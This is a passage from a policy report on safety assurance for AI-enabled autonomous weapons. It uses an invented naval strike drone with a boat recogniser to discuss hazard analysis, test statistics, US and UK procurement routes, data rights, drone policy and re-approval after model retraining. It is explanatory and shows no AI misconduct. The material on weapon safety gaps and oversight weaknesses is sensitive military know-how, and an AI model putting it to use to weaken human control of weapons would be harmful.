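- Could it be dangerous to abort? Yes, if the warhead has armed and the aircraft returns to the ship.
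- Could the abort come too early, too late or out of order? Yes, it could come too late to miss the boat.
- Could it stop too soon or last too long? Yes, if the aircraft resumes its dive when the radio signal fades.

The method identifies the armed warhead as a hazard even though nothing has broken, while a list of component failures could easily miss it. Mutuel reported that using the method on a planned family of Army aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases for several disciplines at once. She also warned that it depends heavily on having the right people take part. The office has started rewriting its own software safety rules for AI, including how it grades the software's control over dangerous hardware, which is the part of MIL-STD-882E that fits trained models worst.

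### One set of test data, three reviewers

The same tests can be strong evidence for one authority and nearly worthless for another. Suppose the navy flies the example aircraft, with a dummy warhead, through 4,000 independent encounters in good weather. In 3,000 it meets civilian boats, and the recogniser marks none of them. In the other 1,000 it meets boats playing the enemy, and the recogniser marks 920, all of which the sailor approves. The flight log also records each dive and the state of the fuze.

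| Reviewer | Question | What the log contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Does the aircraft stay within its cleared limits whatever the recogniser does? | The recogniser called for 60 dives that were too steep, and the monitor blocked them all | How reliable the monitor is over thousands of dives |
| Explosives | Could a live warhead come back to the ship? | The aircraft broke off 30 dives by itself, and the dummy fuze had already armed in every one | Whether the fuze could arm early for other reasons |
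| Autonomy | Does a person really decide what the aircraft attacks? | The sailor approved 920 marks, all of them correct | Whether the sailor would have rejected a wrong one |

The model made no false marks in 3,000 encounters, which supports a false-mark rate below 1 in 1,000 in good weather. The aviation reviewer hardly needs this result because that reviewer cares about the monitor. The monitor's 60 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 20, but it is ordinary software, so engineers can inspect its code and send it thousands of simulated commands on the ground.

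A single armed return proves to the explosives reviewer that the hazard exists, and 30 out of 30 suggests a design fault. The remedy is to change the fuze or the control software, since a better recogniser would only make the problem rarer.

The autonomy reviewer has the least evidence because the recogniser never made a false mark, so the sailor never had a chance to catch one. The log would look the same whether the sailor checked every picture carefully or pressed "approve" without looking. Testers could find out which happens by inserting false marks without warning the crew. If sailors caught all 299 of 299 false marks, the navy could claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 under those conditions. The lawyers and the officials who set the ethical rating under JSP 936 could use the same result.

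Reviewers can spot these gaps only if the records show them. The British ministry's handbook for AI developers has templates for a model card, which covers one model's purpose, performance and limits, and a system card, which covers the risks of the whole system. Whittaker stresses in *AI and Defence* that suppliers need evidence at both levels. A model card for the recogniser could truthfully report no false marks in 3,000 encounters. The 30 armed returns would appear only on the system card, if the company that wrote it had access to the fuze data.

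## How does the way a system is bought change the safety checks?

The way a system is bought affects what safety evidence is paid for and whether the company holding it is free to share it with a regulator. The buying route determines when a programme must have its evidence ready, what it can leave for later, and which company keeps the records. On every route, someone has to accept the remaining risk, and the routes differ mostly in how much that person knows when they accept it.

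### American routes

The Pentagon's purchasing rules offer several routes, which call for safety evidence at different times.

| Route | Expected pace | When safety evidence is due | What may wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major programme | Often ten years or more | In stages, before officials approve development, early production and full production | Little that affects safety |
| Rapid prototyping | A prototype that works in realistic conditions within five years | Before each test, and before a unit keeps the prototype | Production quality, long-term support and much of the operational testing |
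| Rapid fielding | Production starts within six months, fielding ends within five years | Before fielding, mostly from earlier work on a proven design | Tests that would repeat earlier ones |
| Urgent purchase | Under two years | A short assessment before deployment | Evidence for wider or longer use, until officials decide whether to keep the equipment |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | A first usable release within a year of initial funding, then at least one a year | With each release | Detailed requirements for later releases |

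Full production of a major programme normally has to wait until operational testers have finished and DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, has reported. Rapid fielding assumes that development is mostly finished, which is risky for a trained model. A recogniser that worked for a coastguard in one sea may look proven even though nobody has tried it with the navy's camera or off the navy's stretch of coast.

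The software route replaces one large review with many small ones, and the team tests and secures each release. That works well when the team controls everything its release can affect. On the example aircraft, the team does not control the fuze or the airframe, and the boards responsible for those still follow the hardware's timetable.

Programmes can also use prototype agreements, which officials call other transaction agreements (OTAs). These are a type of contract, so a programme can combine them with several of the routes above. Congress exempted them from most of the rules for ordinary federal contracts to attract companies that don't usually work for the Pentagon. An ordinary contract includes standard clauses on data, inspection and audits, but in an OTA the two sides negotiate them. A contractor has to follow MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard, only if the agreement requires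 it. Otherwise, the navy's engineers have to work out the hazards of a design they didn't make.

The way a system is bought also changes who pays for safety evidence and when. On a traditional development contract, the government usually pays for each hazard analysis and test report as a listed item. A company selling a finished product has already paid for tests it chose for its own reasons, and it owns the results. The buyer gets the product sooner and at a lower price, but pays later to fill any gaps in the evidence, typically after it has come to depend on the product.

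Pentagon leaders are pushing for the faster routes. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a primary buying criterion in the department's AI strategy is whether vendors' newest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. The strategy also calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers", which include testing and certification. The 30-day target concerns publicly released models, so it affects planning software more than a purpose-built recogniser. Still, at 100 independent trials a day, the 2,995 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take all 30 days, leaving no time to prepare the tests or fix a fault.

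### British routes

Britain's standard procurement route runs through concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal, after a "pre-concept" phase in which officials consult the people concerned. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026) still refers teams following this route to JSP 376, its *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024). Under that policy, the Senior Responsible Owner starts the safety case before the concept phase and remains accountable until the system enters service, when its user takes over. Approving officials formally decide on a business case at the end of each of the first three phases.

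The programme has to estimate the cost of its safety work early and pay for it throughout. It can trade one performance requirement against another, but it can't trade away the duty to make the remaining risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The specialists who advise the investment committee check whether the programme is following the policy and give no opinion on whether the product is safe. Approval to spend the money is therefore not a safety approval, though a supplier could easily mistake it for one.

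Urgent requirements arise when a new threat or a danger to life can't wait for the normal purchasing cycle. The Ministry of Defence's *DSPCR Chapter 9* (2025), guidance that stopped applying to new purchases in February 2025, gives average times for awarding a contract. The two standard competitive procedures took 200 and 167 days, and their accelerated versions took 88 and 75. Buying from a single supplier without competition took 164 days, only three days less than the faster standard procedure. Most of the time went on internal work such as setting the requirement and approving the business case.

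Safety testing can take longer than the purchase. The Defence OME Safety Regulator's *DSA 03-OME Part 1 (JSP 520)* (2020) gives the example of rifle and machine-gun ammunition, which typically needed 12 to 18 months of trials to support a service life of five to ten years. When operations used up ammunition faster than the usual manufacturers could replace it, the regulator introduced a streamlined process for new suppliers, with shorter tests to support a required shelf life of only three years. An urgent programme could similarly seek approval to use a recogniser only on one coast, in daylight, for six months.

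For urgently bought munitions in general, the Defence OME Safety Regulator accepts that a team may not be able to meet every requirement before the weapon enters service. The team must still show that it can manage the main risks. It looks first for the most likely serious accidents, takes advice from an explosives specialist, and relies on training as a safeguard only as a last resort. It records the known shortfalls and tells the people deploying the weapon about them. If the forces keep the weapon after the emergency, the team must meet the full requirements "within a reasonable timescale" agreed with the safety review panel.

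Newer rules seem stricter. The Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 03.OME DCOP 118* (2025) required somebody to attest that a new munition meets the acquisition regulations before it enters service, whether it was bought urgently, off the shelf or by any other process. The regulator moved that wording out of the code in February 2026, but the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA 02.OME Regulations* (2026) still include certification. Under the Defence Safety Authority's *Defence Ordnance, Munitions and Explosives (OME) Regulations* (2024), teams that can't comply fully can apply for a waiver. Taken together, these documents most likely mean that an urgent programme can still put off some evidence, but needs the regulator's written agreement first.

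JSP 376 also covers innovation purchases and experiments. Before any trial, accountability must be agreed and the risks assessed. The trial should also produce an account of how the system could later meet the full safety requirements. Any early version given to users must first have a safety case, like any other product, or else exemptions or waivers. On paper, this is stricter than the American prototype routes. But the chapter on non-standard purchases, which should explain how to do all this quickly, was still marked "to follow" in the 2024 version.

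Equipment that Britain buys for Ukraine needs far less safety evidence than usual. Ownership and risk pass to Ukraine on delivery, according to *Support to Ukraine & Op SCORPIUS* (2024) by Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's buying organisation. A team that buys equipment purely as a gift therefore only has to show that it is "not unduly unsafe", for example with a user manual and handling instructions, and can use evidence from other governments. An optional checklist covers whether the equipment will be connected to other systems and whether a specialist should review the testing of any critical software. If British personnel take part in development, trials or training, the normal rules apply to that work.

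A minimal British safety file makes sense for a drone given to Ukraine, which is fighting a war and can judge the risk for itself. It could cause trouble if the Royal Navy later wanted the same drone for its own sailors. Even if the drone had flown thousands of missions, the file might hold little more than the manual and a completed checklist.

### Evidence that nobody collected

A prototype bought through a route with lighter safety checks can become standard navy equipment without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the navy buys 20 of the example aircraft under a prototype agreement and flies them from a beach for a summer with dummy warheads. The trial goes well, a crisis begins, and the navy wants them on a frigate by Christmas.

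| Missing evidence | Why the trial managed without it | Can the navy still get it? |
|---|---|---|
| How the warhead reacts to heat, vibration, salt and fire | The aircraft carried dummies | Yes, by testing real warheads for months and destroying some of them |
| Whether the ship's radar can disturb the fuze | The aircraft flew from land | Yes, with tests on board |
| How the recogniser performs in haze and winter seas | The trial took place in summer | Yes, but only when the weather turns bad |
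| Which pictures trained the version now on board | The developers retrained it often | Only if the company kept the records |
| Hazard analysis from the design stage | The agreement didn't ask for it | Engineers can repeat the analysis, but changing the design will now cost more |

Money and time can fill the first three gaps. The last two are harder to fill because the evidence comes from decisions the developers made while designing the aircraft, and a team can't go back and follow a different process.

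The trial is also weaker evidence of safety than its success suggests. If the 20 aircraft made 500 flights and no fuze armed early, the formula for tests without failures rules out only an early-arming rate above about 1 in 167, and the fuze standard's limit is far lower. The flights are good evidence that the aircraft is useful, so a commander who has seen it work may reasonably feel that the remaining paperwork is a formality.

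In the United States, an urgent purchase leads to a review of whether to end it, continue it or turn it into a normal programme. In Britain, the team must keep collecting safety evidence while the purchase still counts as urgent. The deadline is weak because "reasonable timescale" sets no date and the weapon is already deployed. The safety authority could enforce an interim approval that set an end date and listed the missing tests.

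### What the contract lets a regulator see

Even when safety evidence exists, the buyer may have no right to it. Under the standard American clauses, the government gets broad rights to data and software it paid to develop, and much narrower rights when a company paid. When both paid, the government normally gets *government purpose rights*, which let the Pentagon use the data and software and share them with other contractors for government work. For ordinary commercial software, the government usually gets the same licence as any other customer. In a prototype agreement, the parties can negotiate the rights.

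These categories come from an age of drawings and source code. With a trained model, the buyer needs to decide how much access it wants to several different things. For the recogniser, the navy could ask for:

- the company's own test report, which is cheap but leaves the company to choose the tests
- permission to run the model on pictures that the company has never seen
- the training data, or at least a detailed account of where it came from and who labelled it
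- the weights, so that another company could retrain the model if the first one went out of business

With the second item alone, a regulator can independently estimate the failure rate. The third item matters after an accident, when investigators want to know whether the training data contained any boats like the one the aircraft attacked. The weights matter more to the people who maintain the system than to a safety authority. The navy should also require the company to report every change to the model.

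Companies have good reasons to resist handing over their data and model weights, which may be the most valuable things they own. A start-up that has to do so may prefer to sell to somebody else. A buyer that insists on owning everything will pay more and attract fewer bidders, so it makes sense to ask first for access to inspect and test. It is best to ask while several companies are still competing, because a company has less reason to agree once it knows the buyer has no alternative. This can happen after a successful prototype, since American law lets the Pentagon give the same company a production contract without a new competition if it chose the company competitively in the first place.

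The UK Ministry of Defence advised urgent buyers to obtain intellectual property rights so that they could hold a competition later. In its guidance on setting safety requirements, it also warns teams about the project risks of inadequate contracts. The best-known British example is the Chinook Mk3 helicopter, which sat unused for years partly because its buyers hadn't secured the software evidence required for airworthiness approval.

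Congress may improve the American starting point. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that both chambers' defence bills for 2027 would make government purpose rights the default in their "right to repair" provisions. The Senate bill defines the rights more narrowly and doesn't address how they would extend to commercial suppliers and subcontractors. That gap could matter a great deal, because the recogniser may well come from a subcontractor. The provisions are also meant to help the services fix their own equipment (Defense Daily, *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY '27 NDAA With 'Right to Repair' Reform*), and a right to the information needed for repairs may not cover the training data.

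### The July 2025 drone memorandum

The most dramatic recent change to a buying route concerns small drones. In July 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), which moved many decisions from specialist offices to commanders. It covers drones in Groups 1 and 2, the two smallest classes, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms). Several changes affect safety:

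- A colonel or navy captain can buy, test and train with these drones, including prototypes and ones that troops build themselves from approved parts.
- The same officer can grant the cyber authorisation, provided that the drone stays off the Pentagon's networks.
- The services must exempt these drones from airworthiness and materiel release rules, "with few exceptions".
- Weapons boards must respond within 30 days to requests to arm a small drone.
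- Units should be able to update software within hours and retrain models every night.

Materiel release is the Army's formal check that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before soldiers receive it. The services may decide what training their small-drone operators need. Hegseth wanted service headquarters to budget for testing and training so that units wouldn't have to pay for them from their operating funds. He also wanted them to rate contracting officers and programme executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness, none of which rewards an official for finding a dangerous fault.

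Hegseth's case for the change is strong on flight safety. He argued that small drones are more like munitions than expensive aircraft, and that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. A two-kilogram quadcopter that falls out of the sky will rarely kill anyone, and soldiers may die because they have never trained with drones. Checking each model as if it were a helicopter would take up scarce engineers' time on minor risks.

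If small drones are munitions, explosives specialists should examine them closely. Hegseth kept the weapons boards but gave them a deadline. The memorandum requires only a response, so a board can meet the deadline by refusing approval or asking for more tests. A unit that retrained its target recogniser every night could have 30 newer versions by the time the board answered.

Other limits remain. Colonels can test small autonomous drones only if the drones are non-lethal and the setting is controlled. The memorandum doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, so an armed drone that selects its own targets still needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. It also doesn't change who can accept mishap risks. Under the normal rules, a senior acquisition official decides whether to accept a Serious risk, so a colonel may be able to buy an armed drone without the authority to accept its risks.

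The weight limit gives designers a strong incentive to stay within it. At 60 pounds, the example aircraft would be in Group 3 and would have to go through the Navy's airworthiness engineers. At 55 pounds, with a smaller engine and the same warhead, it would normally be exempt, though it would be just as dangerous to a fishing boat.

Units usually get drones through the Blue List, a catalogue of approved drones and parts. Items on the list come with a cyber authorisation, and any unit can buy them. Reviewers mainly check whether a product complies with the law on foreign components and has a trustworthy supply chain, so a listing is useful evidence about security and origin but doesn't prove that the drone can carry explosives safely. The planned version of the list will add user ratings and test results.

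### A warhead for any drone

The Pentagon also buys explosives for these drones separately. In May 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced five winners of a competition for cheap payloads that fit easily onto small drones. The competition is part of Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme. Four winners are small or specialist companies (Bravo Ordnance, Kela Technologies, Kraken Kinetics and Mountain Horse Solutions), and the fifth is Northrop Grumman, one of the largest defence contractors. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*, reports that officials reviewed entries from 17 vendors. They checked how each payload connected to various electronic safe-and-arm devices, which prevent an explosive from going off too soon, and whether it was compatible with the drones under consideration.

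Buying payloads this way lets the Pentagon change its drone supplier without designing a new warhead, and lets explosives experts study five payloads thoroughly instead of dozens superficially. But five payloads, four arming devices and ten drones would make 200 combinations. Giving each one the 299 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 would take almost 60,000 trials.

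Nobody will do that, so engineers have to rely on a shared interface. If they specify exactly what passes between the drone, the arming device and the payload, they can test each of the 19 products against the specification. This is the reasoning behind the Pentagon's "modular open systems" policy, which has applied to major programmes since 2019. According to a teaser for another article on the Defense Daily page, a congressional auditor believes the Pentagon is lagging in putting the policy into practice.

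A good specification also has to cover things that don't pass through the connector, such as the payload's effect on the drone's weight and balance, and the chance that the drone's radio might interfere with the arming device. Arming is the most difficult part, because a missile's fuze can sense the violent acceleration of launch, but a small quadcopter takes off gently. The designer may therefore have to use data from the drone's autopilot, such as height or distance flown, as one condition for arming. The safety of the explosive then depends partly on flight software that another company wrote and that a unit may update within hours.

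When a drone and its payload come from different makers, it is unclear who is responsible for the safety of the combination. Each maker can vouch for its own product, but the colonel who buys both probably lacks the engineers to analyse the pair. The weapons board is the body most likely to consider them together, when it receives an arming request, but it has 30 days to answer, and its answer may not cover the next software version. MIL-STD-882E requires somebody to accept the risk of the particular configuration, but Hegseth's memorandum didn't name an official who must sign for each pairing.

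British policy is clearer about this. The Ministry of Defence makes the Senior Responsible Owner accountable for safety across the programme, and tells them to pay special attention to where its parts connect to each other or to another programme's equipment. The Defence Safety Authority also required a new attestation for major changes to an existing munition's configuration, role or environment. Moving an approved warhead onto a new drone would probably count as such a change. But the owner then has to find time and money to assess each pairing, which is the kind of work Hegseth wanted to cut.

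### The portfolio manager

In June 2026 Hegseth gave one official, the direct reporting portfolio manager for unmanned systems, authority over most of the Pentagon's uncrewed systems. The portfolio covers aircraft in Groups 1 to 3, most uncrewed boats, ground vehicles, defences against drones, and software for autonomy and swarms. It excludes existing major programmes and the Navy's medium uncrewed ship. The example aircraft would be in the portfolio unless it already belonged to a major programme.

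The manager has more formal power over safety than any official had under the earlier drone policy. The Department of War tells the manager to set safety certification standards for the whole portfolio, decide whether programmes pass their main milestones, judge when a system is ready for mass production, and oversee operational testing. The manager can also stop any system from being fielded, as far as the law allows, and can direct the services to use OTAs.

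A manager with these powers could fix the payload problem by writing one arming standard for all small drones and refusing to buy anything that doesn't meet it. However, the portfolio's list of systems doesn't include munitions or payloads. Hegseth presumably meant the portfolio's "associated activities" to include warheads attached to drones, but he didn't say so. He also didn't say whether the manager's standards would replace those of the Navy's explosives board and airworthiness engineers or be added to them.

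The manager's independence is a bigger concern, because the same person sets the safety standards and has to deliver drones in large numbers, under instructions that "speed of execution is paramount". In Britain, a separate authority writes the regulations and the programme follows them. The American manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who also chairs the manager's advisory board and can waive the senior autonomy review in an urgent case. That board includes three of the four officials who conduct the senior review, but not the under secretary for policy, whose office leads on the autonomy directive. The manager must still coordinate with that office on changes to the directive.

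### Project Agincourt and the planned command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Five months earlier, Inside Government Contracts reported, he had promised a smaller "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing command. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer.

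The project designs the command and tries out a buying process in which troops, developers and manufacturers work together. It doesn't appear to approve weapons. According to the National Law Review, the portfolio manager's organisation will handle development testing, and a Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The services will still spend most of the money. In October the Army announced its own acquisition executive for autonomy, so an Army drone programme may now have two senior buyers above it.

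In a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems grow and which they cut. They promised not to declare systems ready on paper. Performance in these settings is good evidence of whether a drone works, but exercises are too small to reveal rare accidents such as early arming. Combat leaves poor records because most one-way drones destroy the evidence when they explode. They gave no date in the letter for the start of operational testing.

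The Senate Armed Services Committee's own plan is a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, also led by a four-star general, which its defence bill would authorise (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The committee said the command would encourage the department "to adopt the future of warfare" (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). According to the National Law Review, the Senate's command would have a budget line, career fields and operational test authority, but less purchasing authority than Hegseth wants.

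| Body | Position in early December 2026 | Safety or test authority |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio manager | At work under the June memorandum | Sets safety certification standards, decides milestones, oversees operational tests, can halt fielding where the law allows |
| Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare | Part of the current plans | Operational testing |
| Project Agincourt | Runs until the command is ready | None of its own on the public record |
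| Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned for 1 October 2027 | Undecided; Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" |
| Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command | Only in the Senate committee's bill | Operational test authority |

Operational test authority would matter for a trained model because a command that runs its own trials could test a recogniser with ordinary crews, in the region where they will use it, before buying thousands. But the command would also be judging a weapon it had asked for. The services' own test organisations already have this conflict of interest, and neither plan clearly states how the new testers would work with DOT&E.

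Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memorandum in which West and Strasiser set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about the command's buying and service-like powers, and 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it. The president can create a combatant command under existing law, but the commander needs Senate confirmation and the wider powers may need new legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The secretary can delegate only powers that the office already has, so the command would probably begin by borrowing test and buying authority from the portfolio manager and the services.

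## What must be approved again when the software changes?

Software teams keep changing a weapon long after the navy has bought it, fixing faults, closing security holes and retraining models on new images. Sending every change back to every safety authority would keep the weapon permanently under review, but sending none would soon leave sailors using a version that no authority had reviewed. Authorities therefore review only *material changes*, which create a new risk or alter a known one enough to need fresh review, and let the programme release the rest itself. Engineers developed the tests for material change on airframes, engines and fuzes, where a small change usually has a small effect.

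### How authorities sort changes

British military aviation has one of the most explicit tests for classifying design changes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Changes in Type Design* requires every change to a certified design to be classified as Minor or Major. A Minor change has "no appreciable effect" on the aircraft's mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or armament system, or on anything else that affects its airworthiness. Every other change is Major. EASA, the EU's civil aviation regulator, uses the same "no appreciable effect" test. The armament system is a recent addition to the British list, and it arguably includes a target recogniser.

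Whether a change is classed as Minor or Major determines who approves it. The type airworthiness authority, the official responsible for the aircraft's design, can approve a Minor change, and so can a design company with the right permission. For a Major change, the official has to apply to the regulator and propose which of the two should check the evidence. The regulator decides who checks it, and issues or updates the certificate in either case. The official also tells the duty holder, who can then review the safety case.

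This leaves the initial judgment to people who may want the change released quickly. As safeguards, they should record their reasons and ask for advice when in doubt, and the regulator can overrule their label.

Canada's armed forces classify a design change by answering a list of questions, and a single "yes" makes the change Major. According to the Government of Canada's *Design Change Categorization*, the traditional idea of a negligible effect is hard to apply to complex, highly integrated aircraft. The Department of National Defence's *Design Change Categorization Checklist* (2019) covers software, missions and the operating environment as well as hardware. The Government of Canada explains that a new mission counts as a design change even if nobody touches the aircraft, because engineers chose the original safety requirements for a particular use. If a navy moved the example aircraft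 from the open sea to a crowded strait, Canadian engineers would have to classify that change.

The U.S. Air Force asks whether a modification affects airworthiness and, if it does, whether the programme must report it. One of its bulletins suggests checking whether the agreed criteria, standards or methods of showing compliance need updating, and whether engineers have to repeat any verification. A "yes" to either is a strong sign that the modification affects airworthiness.

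The Army Fuze Safety Review Board reviews modifications of any size that affect fuze safety and, as Barth reports, anything else its chairman thinks necessary. A change to another company's software therefore needs review if it affects when the fuze arms. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the connection and tell the board.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a new senior review of a modified autonomous weapon if it differs so substantially, for example in its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, that it falls outside the earlier approval. Whether it does depends heavily on how officials worded that approval. Version 12 of a recogniser is outside an approval of "version 11", but may well be inside an approval of a recogniser that marks six named types of boat within stated error limits.

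A modification that makes an existing weapon autonomous also needs the review, unless one of the exemptions applies. Even a tiny modification can do this. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator to make the final decision to attack. Changing one setting might remove that wait.

### Why retraining defeats sorting by size

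Suppose engineers raise the example aircraft's minimum height from 50 metres to 60 by changing one number in its software. They can list every part of the software that uses that number, test those parts, and argue that everything else works as before.

Suppose the team adds 3,000 pictures to the recogniser's training data and trains it again. The code around the model may not change at all. The file of weights stays the same size, but nearly every number in it changes slightly, and almost every number contributes to every answer, so nobody can list the affected parts. A programme that sorted changes by counting lines of code would class this one as minor, along with spelling corrections.

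Average results can hide the damage too. In this invented example, retraining makes the recogniser better at ordinary boats and much worse at a rare kind:

| | Share of all boats | Labelled wrongly before | Labelled wrongly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boats | 99% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Tall-masted fishing boats | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| All boats | 100% | 1.01% | 0.99% |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will see a slight improvement, although the recogniser now mislabels ten times as many tall-masted boats.

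A large code change can also have little effect on a model's answers. Engineers might rewrite thousands of lines that load pictures into the model and find that the model gives identical answers on every test.

"No appreciable effect" is a better criterion than the size of the change, but the programme has to apply it before the review. To find out whether retraining has appreciably changed a model's behaviour, the programme must run most of the tests that the review would require. The Air Force's question about whether verification must be repeated reflects this best, because the answer for a retrained model is always yes. But then every retraining is a material change, and a team that retrains every two weeks would always be waiting for review.

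### What JSP 936 requires after an update

The British ethics and assurance rules largely do not sort changes to the model itself. Whenever a team updates its AI, for example with new training data, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the team to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour. The ministry gives two reasons for retesting what already worked, which is called *regression testing*. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, where a model loses an old skill while learning a new one, as the recogniser in the table did with tall masts. The other is *model drift*, a gradual change in how well the model performs.

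For the retests, the ministry wants verification pictures collected separately from the training pictures where possible. If all the new training pictures came from one harbour, the verification pictures should come from another. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the features of that harbour would pass.

Users have to take part in testing after retraining, which is easy to overlook when the screen looks the same. Sailors learn which mistakes a recogniser tends to make. If version 11 often confused tugs with attack boats, an experienced sailor would look closely at anything resembling a tug. Version 12 might identify tugs correctly but confuse other boats, and the sailor would still be checking the wrong ones.

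The person who owns the risk must also have enough information about a retrained model, including its known errors and the conditions it was built for, to understand the danger of using it.

The team must also show that the AI still performs satisfactorily after a substantive change to the equipment around the model, such as a new processor or operating system. A new chip might round the model's numbers differently, which would change a few borderline answers even if the model itself stayed the same.

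Once the update is in use, somebody must monitor its performance and the conditions around it as often as the context requires. For important or risky decisions, a relevant expert should also check the AI's output.

JSP 936 doesn't specify how many old tests a team must repeat after a software change, or how much worse a model may get at one task in exchange for improving at another. The team has to justify its own choices, and a reviewer who has seen only the overall score may not know which questions to ask.

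### The American software instruction

American policy now strongly encourages frequent releases. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers nearly all the department's software, including embedded and commercial software. It excludes research and prototype software until it enters acquisition or operational use. The instruction makes the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route for buying software.

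The central idea is continuous delivery, in which teams are to treat software as never finished and use automated pipelines to build, test and deliver each change. Testing, security scans and compliance checks, which used to be gates at the end, become continuous. Operational testers must accept automated test results and data from equipment in use as evidence if these are realistic enough.

The British ministry is warier of this way of working. JSP 936 allows teams to choose it, but warns that it can cause trouble in systems that have to be dependable, because developers plan and code the next release while tests on an earlier one are still running.

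The American instruction has stricter rules for code written by AI. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. Developers must treat the code as unverified and remain fully accountable for the result. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) noted that personnel could be held responsible if things go badly.

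If an AI coding assistant rewrites the routine that aborts the example aircraft's dive, a person plainly has to approve the change. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a retrained recogniser. A programme could argue that it does, because a training algorithm produced the new weights and so, in a sense, a machine generated the change. It could also argue that the rule doesn't apply, because the surrounding rules are about AI that writes software.

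Other parts of the instruction fit the recogniser better. For each AI-enabled capability, the Department of War wants measurable benchmarks, proof before deployment that the system meets them, and continuous monitoring afterwards. The service that owns the system defines the benchmarks, so an unambitious service could set them low. Teams must also keep a record of models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. After an accident, investigators could use this record to find out which pictures the version on board was trained on.

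Monitoring may be the hardest of these promises to keep. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team can't reliably promise quick corrections if it doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its system.

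The instruction doesn't change the role of any weapon safety board. It requires the services to adapt older processes, including acquisition, cyber security and testing, to continuous delivery, but it doesn't mention fuze boards, airworthiness offices or Directive 3000.09. The under secretary for research and engineering still sets policy on system safety. Because the list is not exhaustive, an official could argue that it also covers the boards, but a programme would be unwise to skip a board on that basis. A software team may therefore have a new version ready every day and still need the fuze board's agreement whenever a change affects fuze safety.

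### One retrained recogniser, seven reviewers

Suppose the enemy paints its attack boats with grey and white stripes, and version 11 of the recogniser starts to miss them. The software team adds 3,000 pictures of striped boats to the training data and produces version 12, leaving the program around the model unchanged. After the trial in which armed warheads came back towards the ship, the navy had already changed the fuze so that it arms only in the last three seconds of a dive.

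| Reviewer | Question about version 12 | What the reviewer can reuse | What has to be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Can it push the aircraft outside its cleared limits? | Airframe and engine tests, inspection of the safety monitor's code | Load on the onboard computer, number of dives the monitor has to block |
| Explosives | Can a live warhead come back to the ship? | Heat, vibration and fire tests, fuze tests | Timing of aborted dives |
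| Autonomy and ethics | Does a person still really choose the target? | Design of the controls, most of the written assessment | Whether sailors catch version 12's own mistakes |
| Lawyers | Is the weapon still lawful in its intended use? | Check against treaties | Error rates for civilian boats |
| Cyber security | Could somebody have tampered with the pictures or the new file? | Approval of the radio link, control station and network | Origin of the pictures, checks on the file |
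| Operational testers | Are the critical safety features as good as before? | Trials of functions that have not changed | Trials with striped boats and ordinary crews |
| Person accepting the risk | Is the remaining risk still acceptable? | The earlier decision, as a starting point | A decision about version 12 |

The aviation reviewer can reuse the most from the earlier approval, since the monitor keeps the aircraft within its limits whichever model is on board. But version 12 might need more computing time, which could slow down the autopilot if they share a processor. It might also trigger the monitor more often. In the earlier trial, version 11 commanded 60 dives that were too steep in 4,000 encounters. If version 12 commands 600 in the same number of encounters, the monitor has ten times as many chances to fail.

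Version 12 may create an explosives hazard even though nobody has touched the warhead or the fuze, so the explosives reviewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that there is nothing to review. The aircraft breaks off a dive when the recogniser's confidence drops. With version 11, this always happened early, before the fuze armed. Version 12 was trained on fewer pictures of striped boats than plain ones, so its confidence may be high at the start of a dive and drop at close range. If the aircraft breaks off in the last two seconds, it turns for home with an armed warhead. Engineers can check for this at low cost by replaying recorded dives through version 12 and noting when its confidence drops. A change like this may never reach an American fuze board, since a programme manager might not realise that new pictures of boats can affect fuze safety.

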